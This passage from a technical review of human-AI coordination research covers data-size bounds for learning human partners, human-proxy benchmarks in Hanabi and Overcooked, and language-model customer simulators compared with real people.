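The assumption that the designer sees $\theta$ fits people worst, since a recording shows a few minutes of behaviour and not the numbers behind it. Rimon and colleagues used the codes from a variational autoencoder in place of $\theta$. Their agent had to find a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle, so tasks differed along one dimension. They trained one version on the sampled tasks alone, and another on the same tasks plus new ones drawn from the smoothed density. With 10 training tasks, both versions failed on new goals. With 20 or 30, the smoothing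 helped modestly. Forty were enough for the version trained without it to come close to optimal, although a bound based on the number of states and actions would have been useless here.

GAMMA could use the same technique by centring a bell curve on each human player's code, instead of a single one on the average code. This would keep distinct groups of players separate.

### Partners who resemble a training partner

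Villin and colleagues do not need a random sample. They assume instead that everybody the agent meets behaves much like one of its training partners. The distance between two partners is the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any state:

$$d(\pi,\pi')=\max_s\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)| .$$

The training partners form an $\varepsilon$-net if every member of the population is less than $\varepsilon$ from at least one of them. For any agent, the expected returns with two partners this close differ by less than

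$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T^2\,r_{\max}}{2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is now the largest absolute reward in one step. The *T* is squared because the partners may act differently at any step, and one different action can change all the rewards that follow. A policy with the best worst-case return on the training partners therefore keeps that guarantee for the whole population, minus this amount. For worst-case regret the amount is twice as large.

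In a game of 300 steps, the difference is at most $45{,}000\,\varepsilon\,r_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, no two returns can differ by more than $300\,r_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/300, or about 0.007. Two people who pick action A 90% and 80% of the time are 0.2 apart, which is thirty times that limit. The designer would need about 150 training partners to cover all the ways people might make a single choice between two actions, and 150 squared, or 22,500, to cover two separate situations. In a kitchen where a soup earns 20 points, guaranteeing an error below 100 points would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0001.

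The practical results were much better than the theorem guarantees. In Villin and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the new partners were at distances of up to 0.5 from the training partners. At that distance, with three rounds and a highest payoff of 5, the theorem permits a drop of 11.25. The cautious agent's lowest return in training was 3, so the theorem guaranteed only that it would earn more than −8.25, which was already certain because the game has no negative payoffs. The agent's lowest return with the new partners was still 3.

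An $\varepsilon$-net gives no stronger guarantee for the average than for the worst case, because the real population could consist entirely of people who resemble the worst training partner.

### Learning from people who adapt to each other

Partners with memory make the problem harder. Loftin and colleagues (2024) ask what a designer can learn from recorded games between randomly drawn members of such a population. Two players repeat a game with *N* actions for *T* rounds, and each has private preferences, so their rewards may differ. The designer wants an agent whose partners do about as well with it as they would with each other.

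The paper considers two assumptions about people, consistency and compatibility. People are consistent if they earn nearly as much as they would have with the best single action in hindsight, whatever the other player does. They are compatible if any two of them, playing together, almost always do about as well as they would in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

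If people are only consistent, even unlimited recordings may not be enough, because the whole population may have settled into an inefficient way of playing. If they are only compatible, they may use their first *k* moves as a handshake and punish anybody who gets it wrong. Suppose the recordings contain *M* of the $N^{2k}$ possible openings, all equally likely. The agent has to guess when it meets an opening it has not seen, and it fails with probability

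$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{N^k}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{M}{N^{2k}}\Big).$$

A three-move handshake with six actions allows 46,656 openings, and the designer must have seen over 44,000 of them to keep the risk of failure below 5%. Some populations remain this difficult even if people are consistent and compatible.

The two assumptions together do shorten the part that the agent has to imitate. Suppose people reach a good arrangement within $\tilde T$ rounds. The agent imitates a member of the population for that long, then commits to a fixed mix of actions based on how the two have played so far. A consistent partner will keep to the arrangement or switch to something it likes at least as well. The part of the error that depends on data is at most

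$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde T^2\log K}{K}$$

after *K* recorded games, where $|\Theta|$ is now the number of possible preference types. The exponent contains $\tilde T$ instead of the full length *T*, which is an enormous saving in a long game. The remaining number is still enormous. With two actions, one preference type and an arrangement that takes five rounds to reach, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes about 17 million games.

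The handshake is a worst case, and people working together in a kitchen are unlikely to punish a stranger forever for a wrong first move. But the result is a reason to measure, in recordings, how quickly pairs of people settle into a way of working. If they settle in the first few moves, an agent needs to learn much less about them than if they renegotiate throughout.

### When a small sample is enough

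None of these guarantees would reassure a designer with recordings of 36 people and no further assumptions. The outlook is much better if people fall into a few groups that each call for the same response from the agent. Suppose there are *k* such groups. A group with share *p* is absent from the sample with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds $p(1-p)^n$ to the share of the population that the designer should expect to have missed. This quantity is never more than $1/(en)$, where *e* is about 2.72. Adding up the groups gives

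$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share of people in unseen groups}]\le\frac{k}{en}.$$

If the population has five groups and the designer samples 36 people, at most about 5% of the population is expected to belong to a group missing from the sample. If returns lie between 0 and 1, missing these groups lowers the average return by at most about 0.05. The bound depends on the size of the minimum coverage set described by Rahman and colleagues, which can be small even when no two people behave alike. It does not depend on the number of possible policies, the number of states or the length of the game.

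The average does not show how people in the missing group fare, and they may get nothing. A designer who cares about the worst-off partner needs the larger samples calculated at the start. In simulation, Teiletche and colleagues found that enlarging the pool of training partners raised the reward obtained with the worst of the unfamiliar partners.

Some evidence suggests that people fall into only a few groups. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people in pilot studies followed a limited number of "dominant" strategies, although very many sequences of actions would have completed the task. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues used this idea in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014) to build a robot that automatically groups recorded sequences into types, learns what users of each type want, and works out a new user's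 type during the task. These were structured jobs with an industrial robot, and people may form more groups in a kitchen, where they have more freedom.

Knowing the groups helps only if the agent can tell them apart in time. Ye and colleagues describe a method that collects a small set of policies covering nearly all the sampled tasks. On a new task, it tries the policy with the highest predicted return and discards it if the rewards do not match the prediction. Over *K* episodes with the same partner, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{CK}$, where *C* is the number of tasks that make up nearly the whole population. No method can do much better in general. They also prove that, for some sets of tasks, even perfect knowledge of *D* reduces regret by no more than a constant factor once the interaction is long enough. The prior matters most at the beginning, so having little data is a greater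 concern for short encounters than for long ones.

A small sample can be enough even if people vary continuously instead of forming groups, as long as they vary along only one or two dimensions, as in the half-circle experiment. A designer can check for this by compressing the data from part of the sample to one or two dimensions and testing how well those dimensions describe the people left out.

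The sample can also be used to estimate the share of the population in groups it missed. This share is about the number of groups with exactly one sampled member divided by the sample size, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If two groups in a sample of 36 people have only one member each, about 6% of the population probably belongs to groups that are not in the data. The estimate applies only to the population the sample came from. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding training tasks may not improve performance unless enough of them are relevant to the target.

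## Whether simulated partners predict results with people

Evaluators must choose partners for testing finished agents, and they know no more about *D* than the agents' designers did. People from the target population would be ideal, but human studies are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly, so most comparisons use human proxies, such as policies cloned from human play.

Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be an agent's average return with the proxies, $J_D(\pi)$ its average return with people, and $e(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J_D(\pi)$ the proxies' error. For two agents *a* and *b*,

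$$J_D(a)-J_D(b)=\big[\hat J(a)-\hat J(b)\big]-\big[e(a)-e(b)\big].$$

If simulated partners shift both agents' scores by the same amount, the error cancels when the agents are compared. Simulated partners can therefore be much too skilled or too clumsy and still rank the agents correctly. They get the ranking wrong when they inflate one agent's score relative to the other's by more than its measured lead.

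In the two-object game, a tester who used a pooled clone, which picks A with probability 0.7 in each round, would choose the agent that does worse with people. An agent that always picks B earns 1.4 with either the clone or people. An agent that starts with B and then adapts earns 1.7 with people who have fixed habits, but only $0.7+(0.7^2+0.3^2)=1.28$ with the clone.

### From cloning to human-regularised learning

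Plain clones can also fail as test partners because one mistake can put a clone in a situation that never occurred in the recordings, where its next action may be arbitrary. Dizdarević and colleagues trained clones on 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from a website for keen players. When the clones played with copies of themselves, about 71% of their games ended with a score of zero.

Human-regularised learning lets a clone improve by practice but penalises it for moving away from human play. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, use the rule

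$$P(a)\propto \pi_{\text{BC}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\{Q(h,a)/\lambda\},$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the clone and $Q(h,a)$ estimates the final score if the player takes action *a* after history *h*. This is Boltzmann rationality with recorded habits as the starting point. It gives the highest expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the clone. Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.6 and plays a card with probability 0.4, and playing is worth one point more. With $\lambda=10$, the probability of playing rises only to 0.42. With $\lambda=1$ it rises to 0.64. A move that people make once in a thousand turns stays rare even at $\lambda=1$, unless it is worth several points.

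Their clone was trained on about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a general board game website. They then used the rule to generate 250,000 new games, estimating *Q* by simulating the rest of the game many times, and trained a second model on those games. Each simulated player had its own $\lambda$, so the second model covers a range of skill. In self-play, its average score was 21.81 with the strongest regularisation and 22.66 with the weakest, compared with 19.72 for the clone.

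They then trained an agent as a best response to this model, again with a preference for human moves. The agent adds $0.1\log\pi_{\text{BC}}$ to each move's value, so a move that people make a tenth as often as another must be worth about 0.23 points more to be chosen. This preference is meant to stop the agent from exploiting quirks of the model that no person shares. During play, the agent also searches ahead to avoid blunders in unfamiliar positions. Hu and colleagues call the method piKL3.

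### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues used a simpler form of human-regularised learning to build standard test partners for Hanabi. They cloned players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved the clones by self-play with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big).$$

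The penalty is largest where the proxy almost never does something that the clone often does, which discourages the proxy from dropping human habits. Practice without the penalty produced players that were weak, incompatible with people, or both. With the penalty, the share of three-player games that ended with a score of zero fell from 71% to 0.3%.

The challenge has four proxies, two for each team size. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the data private but have released 3,079 games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. To enter, researchers register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the hosted proxies. Allowing only one run prevents them from gradually tuning their agents to the proxies. The results go on a public leaderboard. Entrants can also try to predict the next move in human games they have not seen.

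The researchers paired the proxies with the original clones to check that practice had not made the proxies less human-like. Most of these games went very well, though some failed completely. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves in unseen human games, 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones they came from. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of turns when a hint was available, compared with 47% in the human games, and they had roughly as much information about the cards they played as people did.

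These checks rule out large differences, but the hint rate is an average over all players, and the pooled clone in the two-object game would pass a similar check on how often it picks A. The Hanabi proxies have memory, so they could in principle keep to one person's style throughout a game, but none of the checks measures whether they do. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies and compare that with playing with other people. They leave this to future work.

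The table shows the first scores. The best responses and the human-regularised agent in the upper rows used only the released games.

| Method | Human games used | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Released | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
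| Human-regularised learning | Released | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | All | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 |

With the 1,858 released games, a best response to a clone scored almost twice as much as self-play but less than off-belief learning, which avoids private codes without using any recordings. With all 101,096 games, the best response scored more than off-belief learning. The test should, if anything, favour agents trained on recordings, because the proxies imitate players from the same website, so the result for off-belief learning is impressive. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small datasets. None of the entries combined off-belief learning with the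 released games, which seems the obvious next step.

What counts as a "small" dataset also varies between studies. The released two-player games contain about 120,000 moves, several times as many as Liang and colleagues had in their 15 Overcooked recordings for one kitchen.

Predicting people and cooperating with them were quite different skills. In the two-player game, the clone had the lowest prediction error of any entry trained on the released games (a cross-entropy of 0.86) and the lowest score. The best response to it had an error of 10.82 and scored over nine times as much. In Hanabi, a player that is usually right can still lose all its points through three wrong plays, and a good teammate doesn't need to choose the move a person would.

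DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received no training on Hanabi. A description of the website's conventions almost doubled its two-player score, but its median score was still zero. With three players, it did better than every other entry limited to the released games. These scores come from only 100 games per version, and language models have improved a great deal since.

### Selecting partners by the responses they need

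The proxies in the challenge represent one community of Hanabi players. A tester without recordings needs another way to choose partners, and *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers one for Overcooked and a football simulator. Its candidate partners have hidden rewards for events in the game, as in the method of Yu and colleagues. However, each candidate has preferences about at most three events and still receives the ordinary reward, which discourages sabotage. Wang and colleagues also train a best response to each candidate.

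From up to 194 candidates per kitchen, the program selects a subset whose best responses differ from one another. Let $\theta_k$ list how often each event happens when the best response to partner *k* plays. The diversity of a set of partners is the determinant of the matrix with entries $K_{kl}=\theta_k\cdot\theta_l$. For two partners this is

$$|\theta_1|^2|\theta_2|^2-(\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2,$$

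which is zero if the two best responses do the same jobs in the same proportions. In one round of the two-object game, partners who pick A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 both need the response B. If $\theta$ counts the response's picks of A and B, it is (0, 1) for both partners and the determinant is 0. For an A-picker and a B-picker, it is (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the determinant is 1. The program therefore prefers the second pair, as somebody assembling a minimum coverage set would. Like FCP, it also adds earlier versions of the selected partners, in this case ones that earn about half as much.

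The agent's score with each partner is its return divided by the return of that partner's best response. Wang and colleagues discard the top and bottom quarters of the scores and average the rest, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers but can also hide poor results with a minority of people. For example, an agent that matches the best response with fifteen of twenty partners and has a return of zero with the other five still scores 1.0.

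To compare test sets, Wang and colleagues had 145 people play with seven agents in two kitchens. The table ranks five of the agents by their scores with people and with three sets of artificial partners. The COLE method adds partners to its training pool one generation at a time.

| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
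| Coordination Ring: people | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Human clones | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit: people | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human clones | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The choice of test partners affects which agent looks best. In Counter Circuit, a tester who relied on self-play partners would have chosen COLE, which came fourth with people, and one who relied on clones would have chosen MEP, which came third. But the evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than clones is weak. The two gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring, so the advantage appeared in only one kitchen. The self-play agent came last in every test, and the other four agents have only 24 possible orders, so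 a random ranking of those four would match the ranking with people one time in 24. HSP also trains with partners made in much the same way as ZSC-Eval's, which could give it an advantage in this test.

Results depend on the choice of kitchens as well as partners. Wang and colleagues found that two of the standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, hardly separated good methods from bad ones, while kitchens with several recipes did. Most studies also test agents in the kitchens where they trained. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent by self-play across a huge number of generated kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines training across many kitchens with a pool of partners in a method called CECP. In its tests in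 100 kitchens new to all the agents, methods trained in a single kitchen failed. Testing only in familiar kitchens would not have revealed this failure, which would matter to anybody who wants a robot to work in more than one home.

### The same agents with proxies and with people

Several studies tested the same agents with both proxies and people, and the same agent usually did best with both. CECP came first in cross-play, with human clones, and with people, although most of its rivals had trained in the test kitchens and it had not trained in any of them. UPD also led with both artificial partners and people. This agreement is encouraging, but each study introduced its own method. Researchers often develop methods using simulated partners, and one that did well with them but failed with people may never have been published.

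Proxies predict the size of a difference less reliably. When people replaced the proxy in the 2019 Overcooked study, the lead of the best response to a clone shrank. In Moving Out, BASS's lead became about six times as large with people as with the proxy.

In the 2022 Hanabi study, an ordinary best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with that clone, but only 16.73 with 56 people whom Hu and colleagues recruited through social media, a board game website and Hanabi chat groups. The drop reflects the people's play more than the agent's. Each person also played one game with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which, and these games averaged only 14.54. The clone was a better player than many of the people it imitated. It scored 19.72 with itself, compared with an average of 15.88 in the recorded games, partly because it always made the move with the highest predicted probability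 and so avoided occasional slips.

| People tested | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Results with real people also depend on who takes part. Experts did best with another expert, who probably followed the same conventions, while beginners and intermediate players scored more with either piKL3 or the plain best response than with an expert. The other two testers, both newcomers, scored nothing with an expert or the best response. The groups are small, and the difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error.

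Hu and colleagues therefore invited experts to play repeatedly with both agents. Over 224 games, the experts averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the best response ($p=0.097$). They got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response ($p=0.058$). Each expert played at most 20 games, so the results may come from as few as twelve people.

Changing the proxies can also change how two methods compare. According to Hu and colleagues, methods that use no human data, including off-belief learning, score about 16 with a clone similar to theirs, while the best response scores about 23. With the proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, off-belief learning scored 21, which was 1.5 points less than a best response based on all the data and higher than a best response based on the released games. The two sets of proxies differ both in how they were built and in whom they imitate,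 so we cannot tell from these results which difference matters more. There is no good reason to prefer either set for testing which method is better with people in general.

### Language models as simulated users

Customer service raises the same problem in conversation. The customer knows what they want, the agent can look up orders and make changes, and both succeed if the agent resolves the request within the company's rules. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, a language model plays the customer. A conversation counts as successful if the company's database ends in the right state and the customer receives any information they asked for.

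Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with real people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three different people for each task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, with a success rate of up to 77.8%.

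The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, whereas a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulated customers also complained less when the agent made mistakes. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users than it did with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions. In a small experiment, they rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the known differences. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its predictions of when the agent would succeed got worse.

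Success rates with simulated and real people can be close on average even when the simulator predicts poorly at particular levels of difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty based on how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection made the average simulated success rate 50%, and the rate with people in the United States was 45.2%. But on tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the first difference may be due to chance, because each task's level was based on five simulated runs, and an agent that failed all five would probably succeed occasionally in further runs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second difference.

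The simulator's errors also varied between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulated test would have been least reliable for the people the agent served worst. Replacing only the model that played the customer changed the success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

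Both studies kept the agent fixed in their main comparisons, so those comparisons show that simulators misjudge how well an agent does, but not whether they rank agents wrongly. The ranking would stay the same if easy customers raised every agent's score equally. That seems unlikely, because an agent that is good at drawing out missing details benefits little from that skill when the customer volunteers them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

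### Partners that people prefer

All these tests rank agents by return, but people care about other things too. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable preferences for putting onions in pots and for plating and delivering soup. In their first experiment, 59 people played with the agent's preferences set to neutral. They scored higher with this agent than with a self-play agent in four of five kitchens, and preferred it in the same four.

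A second experiment measured people's preferences separately from their scores. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with an agent they could adjust, three with an agent whose settings they could see but not change, and three with an agent whose settings they could not see. They then chose a partner for a tenth round. After each round, they rated the partner on a 21-step scale. At the same score, they rated the adjustable agent 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings and 0.83 steps more enjoyable than the one with visible but fixed settings ($p<0.001$ for both). In the first comparison, an extra dish raised enjoyment by 1.23 steps, slightly less than being able to see and control the settings did. In both kitchens, people were most likely to choose the adjustable agent for the last round.

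People did not always use this control to raise their score, although they earned a bonus for each dish. In three kitchens, the most popular choice was to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. But people had only three rounds with the adjustable agent before the final choice, so some may not have known which settings worked best. Control also raised expectations, and when people had chosen the settings themselves, their ratings depended more on whether the agent followed them.

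Jha and colleagues also found that scores and ratings can differ in how much they favour an agent. When paired with people, their agent outscored agents trained with a population of partners, but people rated it above the agents from every other method in the study.

A designer could add control or predictability to the reward, but would first have to find out how much people value them. Simulated users are not yet a good way to measure this. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that the human customers rated. Its ratings were much higher than theirs, both for how human-like the agent was and for willingness to use it again. The benchmark's reward was no better as a guide to satisfaction. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark scored as failures, and judged 33% of its successes to be failures or only partly successful.
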